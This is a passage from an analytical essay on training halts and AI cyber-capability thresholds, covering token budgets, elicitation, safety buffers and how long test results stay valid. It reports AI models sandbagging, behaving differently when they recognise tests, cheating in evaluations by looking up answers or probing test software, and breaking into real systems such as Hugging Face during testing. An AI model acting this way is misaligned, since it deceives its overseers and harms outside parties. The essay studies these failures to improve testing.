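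Other studies show that the gain from a larger budget varies a good deal. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) compared two unnamed models at a range of simulated token budgets. One often hit its token limit on Cybench, yet a much larger budget barely raised its success rate. The other passed 50% on the easier InterCode tasks with only 125,000 tokens. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on Cybench rose with spending, but on BOTS v1, a benchmark of defensive security work, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a lower cost than some other models.

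So a tester can't take the slope from another model or set of tasks. Testers also need to check a flat curve before treating it as the model's limit. Wei and colleagues' agent stopped improving at about 40 rounds partly because it was repeating itself, and a scaffold with better memory might have kept it improving.

### Working out where a score crosses a line

Across AISI's tasks, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustrative example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million.

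The budget grows 25-fold between those two points, which is $\log_2 25 \approx 4.64$ doublings. Dividing the 25-point rise by 4.64 gives about 5.4 points per doubling. With the budget $B$ in millions of tokens, the success rate in percent is

$$s(B) \approx 5 + 5.4\,\log_2\left(\frac{B}{2}\right)$$

Suppose a rule halts training when a model scores 20%. The model has to gain 15 points over its score at 2 million tokens, which takes about 2.8 doublings, so it reaches the threshold near $2 \times 2^{2.8}$, or 14 million tokens. With the same weights and scaffold, the model scores 17.5% if a tester allows 10 million tokens, so training continues, and almost 23% if the tester allows 20 million, so training stops.

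The same slope would explain Heron's whole rise from 38 to 57 if the second team's budget had been 11 to 12 times the first team's. That increase is near the bottom of the range that AISI and Irregular found recent models could use.

The figure of 14 million assumes a straight line, which two points can't establish. If most of the gain came from tasks that the model solves only after 10 million tokens, its score would cross 20% later. The line also can't hold for every token budget, since it reaches zero at about 1 million tokens and eventually passes 100%.

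A tester can measure how the score actually changes with the token budget without extra runs. They give every attempt the largest budget and record how many tokens the model had used when it succeeded. To get the score at 10 million tokens, they count only the successes that came before that point. *Beyond Success Rate* recommends this kind of comparison, which uses the same model, tasks and completed run. The results can be slightly off if the scaffold tells the model how much budget remains, because a model with a smaller budget might work differently.

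AISI suggests that testers may eventually need to estimate long-run performance by extrapolating from shorter, cheaper runs. For a threshold, such an estimate would be a reasonable warning signal but a poor substitute for the long runs. On 8% of AISI's tasks, successes came only after 10 million tokens, so testers who stopped there would have to predict them from runs with no successes on those tasks.

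### When to stop raising the budget

If every doubling adds the same number of points, the score does not level off within the range where that pattern holds, so the tester needs some other reason to stop.

Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. When the budget is very small, almost every attempt fails, so the cost per success is high. A larger budget brings more successes and lowers it. If the budget keeps growing, the cost per success eventually rises again, because the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it can't solve. AISI and Irregular saw this pattern on the difficult tasks they examined. They recommend finding the lowest point to measure ability without overspending.

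The table applies this to the 5%-to-30% example, assuming that every attempt uses its full budget at 20 cents per million tokens, or $10 for 50 million.

| Token budget per attempt | Success rate | Tokens per success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 2.8% | 54 million | $11 |
| 2 million | 5% | 40 million | $8 |
| 3 million | 8% | 37 million | $7 |
| 5 million | 12% | 41 million | $8 |
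| 14 million | 20% | 70 million | $14 |
| 50 million | 30% | 167 million | $33 |

In this example, the model uses the fewest tokens per success at a budget of about 3 million tokens, where it succeeds 8% of the time. A tester who stopped there would report a score far below the 20% threshold and would miss that the model crosses it with less than five times that budget.

The budget with the lowest cost per success is still worth finding, because it shows how an attacker with many possible targets would spend money. Someone who needs to break into any one of a thousand companies will make short attempts and move on. Someone who wants a particular company will pay $33 for a success instead of $7. The tester should therefore treat the lowest-cost budget as a minimum and keep raising the budget until it reaches what the most determined attacker covered by the rule could pay. If the score is still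 rising at that budget, the tester should say so in the published result.

The cost rises slowly at first, but on the same line, going from 30% to 50% takes another 3.7 doublings, to about 660 million tokens, or roughly $130 per attempt. Running 100 tasks with ten attempts each would cost about $130,000. A large developer can afford that, but outside testers may struggle to. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rising computing costs and the pace of new models are putting pressure on the researchers who do this work. If a halt depends on outside tests, the drafter should settle who pays for them.

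### Repeating attempts and publishing the limits

A model close to the trigger level can score above or below it by luck. Suppose its true average is 45 of 100 tasks, the trigger level is 50, and the tester makes one attempt at each task. Luck matters most if the model has the same 45% chance of solving every task, and it would then score at least 50 in about 18% of tests. With ten attempts per task, its average would reach 50 in about one test in a thousand.

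A model that should have triggered the halt can also score too low by chance. On the same assumption, a model with a true average of 55 would score below 50 in about 13% of single-attempt tests. A developer who could run the test several times and report only the lowest score would soon get a score below 50. The rule should set the number of runs in advance and count every completed run.

Repeats also help the tester judge whether an attacker would do better with one long attempt or many short ones. In the example above, one attempt with 50 million tokens succeeds 30% of the time, while sixteen attempts with 3 million tokens each use about as many tokens in total. Those sixteen could solve between 8% and 74% of the tasks at least once, depending on how often they succeed on the same tasks, so the tester again needs results for each task.

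AISI and Irregular want testers to report the limits on tokens, turns, cost and time along with the score. Some organisations do, but the practice isn't consistent. A useful entry for Heron might be "38 of 100 tasks at 2 million tokens per attempt, averaged over ten attempts, safeguards off, still gaining 5 points per doubling of the token budget". Anyone who read that in January would have expected a score above 50 with about six times the budget, which they couldn't have predicted from the score of 38 alone.

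### Why a score comes out too low

Refusals are the easiest cause of low scores to spot. They appear in the transcripts, often in the first reply, and the score jumps when the tester switches to a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Partial refusals are harder to spot because the model may start a task and then stop before the last step, or give vague advice instead of acting.

When a token budget is too small, attempts reach the cap while the model is still finding new information. Testers should check when the successes occurred. If many came in the last fifth of the budget, a larger budget would probably have produced more.

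Weak tools leave errors in the logs, such as commands that time out or replies that the scaffold can't parse. If a model gets stuck at a step in only one scaffold, the tester should suspect that scaffold. If it and other models get stuck there in every scaffold, the task may be faulty.

The hardest cause of low scores to detect is a model recognising that it is being tested, an ability O'Brien calls "evaluation awareness" in the paper of that name. Recognition alone doesn't lower a score, but it becomes a problem if the model then sandbags, or deliberately underperforms, to look less dangerous.

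In 2026, some models became more likely to recognise that they were being tested. Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity during simulated conversations designed to reveal bad behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model thought it was being tested and that this affected a substantive choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) compares this with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models, and criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how much the recognition changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

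A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behaviour a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting but dishonest shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, on a single task, and calls it very tentative.

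Both results show that testers can no longer assume a model would behave the same way outside the test, though neither shows a model hiding its hacking ability. In a hacking test, that difference in behavior could lower a model's score even if the model didn't intend to deceive anyone. A model that avoids questionable shortcuts because it thinks it is being graded might take them when working for a criminal, and some of those shortcuts could be the quickest way into a network.

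Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes how testers might catch sandbagging by looking for odd patterns in a model's scores. Models usually do better on easy tasks than on hard ones, so a model deserves a closer look if it fails easy hacking tasks while solving harder ones. It also deserves one if it scores well below the trend of earlier models. Underperformance is conspicuous when it is limited to a few tasks, and ordinary development is more likely to train it out of the model when it affects many.

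Fine-tuning is a more direct check. The tester trains the model on some hacking tasks and measures it on others. Redwood argues that a few examples may be enough to remove sandbagging, as they are for refusals, because "don't hold back" is a simple lesson. A large jump after a handful of examples would suggest that the model already had the ability. Reinforcement learning is also possible, because hacking tasks have a clear success signal, but a model could defeat it by never trying the strategies that work, since training can't reward strategies the model doesn't try. Redwood suggests that people propose specific strategies and check that the model really carries them out.

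Developers can test such checks by building a model that deliberately hides an ability and seeing whether testers recover it. Success is encouraging but not conclusive, since a model built to underperform may do so differently from one that learned to underperform unprompted. In December 2025, AISI published a study of ten methods for detecting sandbagging.

Redwood did not think models at the time could sandbag on chosen tasks, and considered it enough to prompt a version that doesn't refuse. The evidence that models recognize tests makes that judgment harder to rely on now. A threshold test should include a round of fine-tuning, even for a hosted model that users will never be able to fine-tune.

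### Why a score comes out too high

An inflated score could halt training needlessly and give developers grounds to dismiss the next score. One common cause is leaked tasks. If a puzzle and its solution were online before training, the model may have memorized the answer. The clearest sign is a much higher score on public tasks than on private ones of similar difficulty. Another is a correct answer without the work that should lead to it. Irregular notes that some older models' published Cybench scores had to be lowered because of leaked tasks.

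A model with internet access can also look up the solution during the test. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes this and other kinds of cheating, including attacking a computer that isn't the target and probing the test software for the answer. AISI used a language model to search the logs for cheating. It found that every model examined attempted to cheat at least some of the time, and that more capable models didn't do so more often.

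Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. The models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI has people review the transcripts behind all its published scores, and says that to its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated them. This review takes time, and there is little of it when a developer is waiting to release a model. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

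A test also needs a rule for unintended solutions. If a model breaks into the grading system, the tester shouldn't count the task as solved, but the break-in may have required more skill than the task did. For a cyber threshold, testers should leave the score unchanged and report the break-in separately as evidence of ability. When OpenAI's models breached the AI platform Hugging Face during safety testing in July 2026, a zero on their assigned task would have been a poor description of what they did.

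Setup errors can raise or lower a score. An error in the cyber range AISI used for the Astra models gave them more access at the start than intended, which made the task easier (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). In another AISI test, a misconfiguration made the task impossible. While trying to cheat, the model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own systems, and set off a security alert.

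Errors that don't set off an alert can last for months. In hacking tests a partner company built for Anthropic, Claude models that were supposed to be offline had access to the real internet, and in four cases they broke into real systems. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, which Anthropic found in August, and only then did it discover the fourth case, from January 2026. A tester can catch many such errors earlier by having a person solve each task in the final setup and by checking from inside the test environment what the model can reach.

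### How long a result stays valid

The score from a careful test applies only to the date of the test. Redwood Research argues that elicitation can limit how much risk a developer has to expect, but only while the model and its surroundings stay fixed.

The developer can't observe every future attacker, so it hires a team to stand in for them and get the most dangerous performance it can out of the model. If the team is at least as capable as the attackers, its best result is an upper limit on theirs. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists who act alone. The team probably has more people and more skill than all such terrorists combined.

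That reasoning and OpenAI's view that a one-time test gives only a lower bound can both be right. A score of 38 means that Heron can solve at least 38 tasks. It is also an upper bound on what a particular group of attackers could get Heron to solve, but only if the developer can show that the testers were better than those attackers.

The comparison no longer holds if scaffolds or post-training improve a great deal after release, because next year's attackers may do better than this year's testers. Redwood doubts that any team could stand in for the entire machine-learning research community. It proposes forecasting the improvements and testing again at intervals. Between tests, the developer treats scaffolds and post-training as fixed. Testers can use newly published methods too, so a team that was ahead of attackers at the last test should still be ahead at the next.

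Repeating the test works reasonably well for a hosted model. Heron's developer could have run it again in April, July and October, for perhaps $10,000 each time, and would probably have seen the score approach 50 before the outside team did. It could then have tightened the safeguards or withdrawn the model. Redwood adds the condition that the software stays secure on the developer's servers, since the developer can't do either to a stolen copy of the weights.

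But a fixed schedule doesn't cover everything that can change. A developer may alter the deployment. For example, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes how OpenAI offered vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that refuses less. A test with safeguards off should already cover fewer refusals, but it wouldn't cover new training or tools in a later version. The drafter should require a new test after any such change, a large fall in prices, or the release of a much better scaffold.

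Redwood's comparison of testers' and attackers' labour and skills also leaves out money, though the AISI and Irregular results show that spending matters too. If a skilled team stops every attempt at $10, its results don't show the most a less skilled group could achieve by spending $100 per attempt. Testers also don't learn of every new method immediately, because criminals and intelligence agencies have no reason to publish theirs. And a team with more skill and labour than lone terrorists may still have less than a state.

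If Heron's weights are open, the developer can still repeat the test and warn people about the result, but it can't control the copies. So the test before release would have to establish an upper bound on what anyone might later do with the model, which Redwood thinks testers probably can't do.

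## Comparing later gains with those of a newly trained model

If Heron can rise from 38 to 57 while nobody trains a stronger model, how much a training halt prevents depends on how much the next model would have added compared with later work on a fixed model.

Let $E$ be the points that better elicitation adds to the old model during the halt. Let $N$ be the next model's lead over the old one when testers treat both alike, and $E'$ the points that elicitation would have added to the next model over the same period. Without a halt, the best available score is the old score plus $N + E'$. With a halt, it is the old score plus $E$. The halt therefore prevents a rise of

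$$N + (E' - E)$$

For Heron, $E$ is 19. Suppose its successor would have scored 60 in the January test, making $N$ 22, and then gained only 10 points because few tasks were left. The halt would keep the best score at 57 instead of 70. If the successor would have gained 25 points, the halt would keep the best score at 57 instead of 85.

Heron exceeds a cyber threshold of 50 in both cases. So a halt can keep the most dangerous model much weaker than it would otherwise have been and still fail to keep every model below the threshold. People often conflate these two aims when arguing about halts.

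### Ten times the tokens against eighteen months of new models

The AI Security Institute's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* provides the most direct comparison for hacking. It tests seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two cyber ranges. One range simulates a 32-step attack on a company network and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Testers count how many steps each model completes.

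With 10 million tokens per run, OpenAI's GPT-4o, the oldest model, completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, the newest, completed 9.8, and each generation did better than the one before. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. The gains showed no sign of levelling off, and the person running the model needed no particular skill to get them.

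If the full 59% applies to Opus 4.6, its average rises from 9.8 steps to 15.6, a gain of 5.8. New models had added 8.1 steps in 18 months, or 0.45 a month, so using ten times as many tokens matched up to 13 months of progress from new models. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at only roughly $85.

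The same increase in tokens adds far fewer steps for an older model. Performance rose log-linearly, so each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps. If GPT-4o also gained 59%, it gained one step per tenfold increase and would need about eight of them to match Opus 4.6 at 10 million tokens. At Opus 4.6's price, one run would cost about $1 billion.

On this line, Opus 4.6 itself would need about 70 billion tokens a run, or roughly $60,000, to average all 32 steps. A ransomware group could pay that, but the estimate extends the line almost 700-fold beyond the largest budget in the study and wrongly treats all steps as equally hard. The best single run completed 22 steps, which would have taken a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours estimated for the whole attack, so the last ten steps account for more than half the work. More tokens also don't always bring more steps.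 The open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

A new model got through those last steps much sooner. In April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6 was released, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

The industrial range was harder for all the models. Even the most recent models in the seven-model study averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the 7 steps, and none completed more than 3.

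### A later version of the same model

Mythos Preview kept improving after its first test. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes tests of a newer checkpoint (a copy of the model's weights saved later in its development). This checkpoint completed the company-network range in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

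The rise from 3 to 6 is weak evidence by itself, because chance alone would give the newer version a lead that large in nearly one comparison in five. The result on the industrial range is more convincing. AISI concluded that a notable jump in ability doesn't always require a new model release.

This case is awkward for a drafter because the model's weights changed but its name did not. A halt that forbids only "new models" might let the developer carry on, whereas one that forbids further training would not.

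### Zero Energy, December 2026

By late 2026, AISI needed a harder test. Its new range, Zero Energy, simulates the office network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The builders had left a weak route for models to find on earlier ranges, but did not deliberately include one in Zero Energy.

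AISI tested three OpenAI models with their safeguards off. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in 12 of 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, as Constantin reported, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

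An increase from a 0% to a 100% success rate is about as large a gain from newer models as a test can show, but it is hard to say how far behind Sol was. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes AISI's caveat that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Giving Sol ten or a hundred times the budget and a scaffold built for long attacks would settle the question, but nobody has published that experiment.

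A long attack also magnifies small differences in how reliably models complete each step. If an attack has 30 steps and any failed step ends the run, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time completes the attack in about 4% of runs, because $0.9^{30} \approx 0.04$. At 99% per step, it completes the attack in about 74% of runs. Real agents can often recover from a failed step, so the actual effect is smaller, but in the same direction.

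Results on separate skills are consistent with this. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with Sol on short challenges. Astra averaged 100% both on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting software flaws, while Sol averaged 94% on the first and 85% on the second. Sol may therefore have failed the whole task despite being fairly close on many of its parts. If so, better elicitation might also have produced a sudden jump from failure to success.

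Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team to notice an intruder and respond. The gap between Astra and Sol might be much smaller on a closely watched network, because the new generation had barely improved at avoiding detection. Astra scored 52% on Irregular's evasion challenges and Sol scored 51%.

The range was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so there were fewer ways in but less to search. Because of the setup error, the models started much like an intruder with a foothold inside the network, but without login details. The result is therefore better evidence of how well they move through a network than of how well they get into one. Thesis9 reports that AISI plans to test these two skills separately in the next version.

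GPT-6.2 Astra needed about 60% less money and time than GPT-6 Astra. A version number doesn't show how much of such a gain comes from a new training run and how much from further work on existing weights. During a halt, an inspector would have to get this from the developer's records.

### Measuring later gains in training compute

Davidson and colleagues made the same comparison in training compute. They call their measure the compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it, they start with a model trained as efficiently as possible with compute $C$ and measure its score with the technique. They then estimate $C'$, the compute that a model without the technique would need to reach that score. The compute-equivalent gain is

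$$\frac{C'}{C}$$

One of their estimates concerns a mathematics benchmark. A model writes many candidate solutions, and a second model, called a verifier, picks the best one. In the basic version, the verifier learns only from whether the final answers were right. Training it on human ratings of each step of the reasoning instead raised the score by about 8 percentage points. For comparison, a model with roughly 200 times the training compute had gained 20 points, going from 52% to 72%. If the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, the technique is worth

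$$\frac{C'}{C} \approx 200^{8/20} \approx 8$$

so it did as much as an eightfold increase in training compute.

Most techniques in the review gave more than a fivefold gain. For comparison, Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-4 used about ten times as much training compute as GPT-3.5. A fivefold gain covers 70% of that generation's increase on a logarithmic scale. Two such gains would more than cover it if they multiplied, but Davidson and colleagues suspect that gains shrink as techniques are combined, and they lacked the data to check.

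There are good reasons not to take these numbers too literally. A straight-line estimate for one combination of fine-tuning and voting among answers was 1.2 million, which the researchers consider implausible. A huge value may just mean that more training does little for that benchmark. Training compute also tends to improve a model at nearly everything, whereas giving it a calculator helps only with arithmetic.

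The measure often fails for agents. A bare model can't run commands, so no amount of extra training would let it break into a network without a scaffold, and $C'$ is undefined. Davidson and colleagues could produce a figure for the LATS scaffold only because its benchmark consists of writing short programs, which a bare model can also do.

They suggest comparing two agent designs instead. For hacking, a tester could use a plain scaffold as the baseline and estimate how much more training a model would need in it to match a smaller model in a better scaffold. This requires a family of models that differ only in training compute, which few outside testers have. Expressing the gain as months of progress in new models, as with the 32-step range, is cruder but needs only results that testers already collect.

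### What GPT-4's post-training added

In 2024, METR published an early comparison of the gains from post-training, scaffolds and a new model on the same 195 fairly easy agent tasks. These included programming, running servers and answering research questions.

GPT-4 with only pre-training completed 5% of the tasks in a simple scaffold. OpenAI's post-training raised this to 30% in the June 2023 release. METR then added better tools, new prompts and a second model that chose the best of eight actions at every step. These raised the score to 38%, a gain too small to rule out chance. In the best scaffold, replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 improved the score by about as much as OpenAI's post-training had.

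So post-training improved performance by roughly as much as a new model generation, and METR's scaffold work by about a third as much. The result is now mainly of historical interest. Only two of the tasks involved hacking, both very easy, and METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the pre-trained version, which probably exaggerated the gain from post-training. Performance had also stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task, whereas recent models are still improving at a hundred times as many.

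One part of the finding has held up better than the rest. If a halt agreement defines "training" as only pre-training, a developer with an unfinished model in storage could still make the kind of improvement that was the largest in METR's comparison.

### Whether stronger models gain more from elicitation

The term $E' - E$ is positive if the next model would have gained more from elicitation than the old one. Davidson and colleagues found signs of this in 2023. Asking models to reason step by step usually helped large ones more than small ones, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools.

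Newer models gained more than older ones from larger token budgets in the hacking tests run by AISI and Irregular. AISI later found the same on its cyber ranges.

The evidence on scaffolds is more mixed, and none of the following comparisons involves hacking. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested several models on a set of questions that require research and tool use. The researchers predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. This was true on the easier questions, but on the harder ones the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds, and the choice of scaffold changed its accuracy by as much as 28 percentage points.

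*AgencyBench* (2026) found that switching from a general scaffold to Anthropic's agent software improved Claude Opus 4.5 by 20.5%, compared with 10.6% and 8.6% for the open models GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2. But Anthropic also makes Opus, which may have given it an advantage, and the comparison covered only ten scenarios. On the coding tasks in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, by contrast, the choice of scaffold mattered much less for newer Claude models than for an older one.

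Benchmark ceilings probably explain most of the conflict here too, since a model that already solves three-quarters of the tasks can't gain 28 points. On tasks it often fails, a stronger model can make more use of a planner, a longer memory or another 50 million tokens. Strong models can still benefit from small changes. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), a slightly different prompt improved an agent built on GPT-5.6 Sol outside the environment that had inspired the change, though the agent used more tokens.

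A cyber threshold concerns long and difficult attacks, and for these $E'$ will usually be larger than $E$. Any single test result therefore goes out of date faster. A halt also becomes more valuable, because it prevents both the next model and its extra elicitation gains.

### The case that a halt is hollow

Someone could use the 13-month figure to argue that a halt achieves little. If $85 of tokens can substitute for a year of new models, a one-year halt might leave attackers as capable as they would have been without it.

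*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) comes closest to this view. It challenges rules that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. A model below the limit might become as capable as models above it if it is given enough compute when used, which could undermine the whole approach. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites a related argument by Hooker, who calls compute thresholds shortsighted because they ignore improvements made when a model is in use.

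A threshold based on measured hacking ability avoids part of this criticism, since a test with a large budget will measure the later gains. But halting training still would not stop those gains, because they come from how the finished model is used.

Cheap models add to the worry. According to AISI, a 100-million-token run with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19 at advertised prices, so one run with Opus 4.6 costs as much as about 70 of these. If the halt applies only to the leading developers, others can catch up. AISI found that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

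The argument is weak on how an old model would keep up for long. Each further tenfold increase in tokens costs ten times as much, and old models stop making good use of the extra tokens. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* accepts this, warning that a GPT-4-level model might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase and that getting past such plateaus takes substantial research. DeepSeek V4-Pro is cheap, but on the 32-step range, with the same 100 million tokens, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model even at its release.

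### The case that a halt still caps the larger gain

The opposing view is that later gains are real but smaller than the gains from training a new model. The table compares the two on tests that measured both.

| Test | Later work on one model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 32-step range, AI Security Institute | Up to 5.8 steps from ten times the tokens | 8.1 steps in 18 months |
| XBOW web hacking tasks, Dhakal and colleagues | 10 points from replacing Codex with a specialised scaffold (GPT-5) | 12 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, 25 to GPT-5.5, all in Codex |
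| Coding tasks, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* | 5 points from moving to the best scaffold (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 24 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4 in one scaffold |
| General agent tasks, METR | 8 points from scaffolds, 25 from post-training | Similar to post-training |

Newer models brought larger gains than post-training in the first three rows and equal gains in the last, though the margin varies a lot. On XBOW, a good specialised scaffold closed most of the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. On the coding tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 54% in its best scaffold, while Opus 4 solved 73% in a scaffold that wasn't the best for the newer models. The coding row measures the older model's gain from a reasonable scaffold. Measured from the weakest one, that gain could have been 20 points.

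Developers also keep releasing more capable models. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task the best models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI held the budget at 2.5 million tokens and used a simple scaffold, so the trend mostly reflects the models. At that rate, task length grows almost sixfold in a year. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could manage 16-minute tasks, so its successors a year later would manage tasks of about an hour and a half. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend by a wide margin.

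A one-year halt would prevent roughly that much growth, and a three-year halt would prevent far more, unless elicitation could keep producing gains as large as those from new models. The GPT-4o results give no evidence that it could. Longer halts therefore have a greater benefit, while a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens might be enough to cancel out a six-month halt.

OpenAI's experience with its Critical threshold also fits this view. OpenAI had rated Sol High, and it could no longer rule out Critical for a new model, Astra. But one case is weak evidence of how often older models will cross a threshold after release, particularly since nobody tried nearly as hard to improve Sol after its release as a state might.

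The main weakness of this argument is that knowing later gains are smaller than those from a new generation of models doesn't tell us whether they will push a model over the threshold. If the best model is just under the threshold when training stops, even a gain much smaller than a new generation's will push it over.

### The case for covering later improvement as well

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues concluded that rules on training should extend to later enhancements and to the way developers deploy models, because monitoring large collections of AI chips can reveal a large training run but not cheap improvements made afterwards by many different people. *Beyond Training* describes a similar view emerging in the literature, that limits on training compute remain useful for deciding which models to examine first but need to be combined with rules for models in use.

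A halt strengthens their case. A company barred from training a stronger model still has its chips and researchers, and will probably use them for post-training, scaffolds and larger budgets. Past elicitation gains came while much of that effort was going into the next model, so they may understate the gains during a halt. This is the most serious objection to relying on the numbers in the table.

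A halt can be useful without covering everything. A halt on new models alone would have kept the world at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol instead of Astra, at least on equal budgets. But it wouldn't reliably keep every model below the threshold.

The drafter can cover some of these gains more easily than others. Large-scale post-training happens at the same few companies and on the same chips as pre-training, so a halt can forbid it and inspectors can look for it. The GPT-4 result and the second Mythos Preview checkpoint suggest that it can produce some of the largest gains. Fine-tuning a downloaded model for a few hundred dollars is much harder to detect, and a ban on better scaffolds would amount to a ban on ordinary software. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* also predicts serious problems with any attempt to extend a training limit to the computing power used to run models.

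A workable halt would therefore stop developers from training their existing models further, including any reinforcement learning or new checkpoints. Those models would still improve by using more tokens and better scaffolds, so the halt would have to start early enough to allow for these gains.

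## Setting the trigger level with a margin for later gains

The more a model can gain before its next test, the earlier a halt must start. If the halt starts only when a model scores at the cyber threshold, a model just below the threshold can cross it a month later because someone wrote a better scaffold. The elicitation margin, which company policies call a safety buffer or safety margin, is meant to prevent this. The idea dates from 2023, but nobody has settled how wide the margin should be.

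### Anthropic's buffers of 2023

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic made the promise to pause that it later withdrew. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy institute GovAI, the promise covered both development and deployment. To keep it, Anthropic needed some warning before a model reached the next level of danger.

Part of the warning came from lenient marking. A model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts, and it met the threshold if it passed half the tasks. A model that succeeds 10% of the time on 50 of 100 tasks, and never on the rest, would therefore meet the threshold with an average score of only 5%. This leniency makes some sense because an attacker who can make seven attempts has a better than even chance on each of those 50 tasks ($1-0.9^7 \approx 0.52$).

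The 10% rule therefore allows for retries without requiring a forecast. It doesn't help with tasks that the model never solves now but might solve in a better scaffold, and it is too strict for targets that give an attacker only one try. It also takes many runs, since a tester needs about 30 attempts per task to have a 96% chance of seeing at least one success from a model whose true rate is 10%. A single success in 30 attempts doesn't prove that the rate is that high, because a model with a true rate of 2% would succeed at least once about 45% of the time.

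Anthropic also set a buffer in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as if they were extra training compute. Its tests were meant to give warning while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. Anthropic retested after every fourfold increase, so training between two tests could leave a factor of only 1.5 for everything else. Three months later, Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the improvements made after training that they reviewed were each worth more than a factor of five. Covering both the fourfold increase and one such improvement would have required a buffer of about 20.

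Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", under which protections start at ability levels below those known to be hazardous. In March 2024, METR recommended a safety margin to cover both a developer's own improvements before the next round of tests and improvements made by malicious or reckless outsiders, particularly if they had stolen the weights.

In its online policy updates, Anthropic (2026) reports that in the first year its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation, such as choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses to be minimal, but it removed the buffer in version 2.0 of October 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluations was "not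 currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". Version 2.0 instead required Anthropic to make a case that each model was far enough from the thresholds, with informal estimates of how later research would change the model's scores.

### What the current texts require

A margin is reliable only if the test accurately measures what the model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies and lists eight with conditions for halting development and seven with commitments on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full capabilities during testing. Magic and NVIDIA are on the first list but not the second, so either company could have avoided its own halt by testing badly.

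Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the fourth version since the company first published it in May 2024, has the closest match to a trigger level. The table compares it with the current texts from Anthropic and OpenAI, and with the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Text | Elicitation | Margin | Retesting |
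|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | No set method | No number | A risk report "every 3-6 months" |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2, 15 April 2025 | "best presently-available scaffolds" | Treats a test as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" | After "any significant change in the deployment conditions" |
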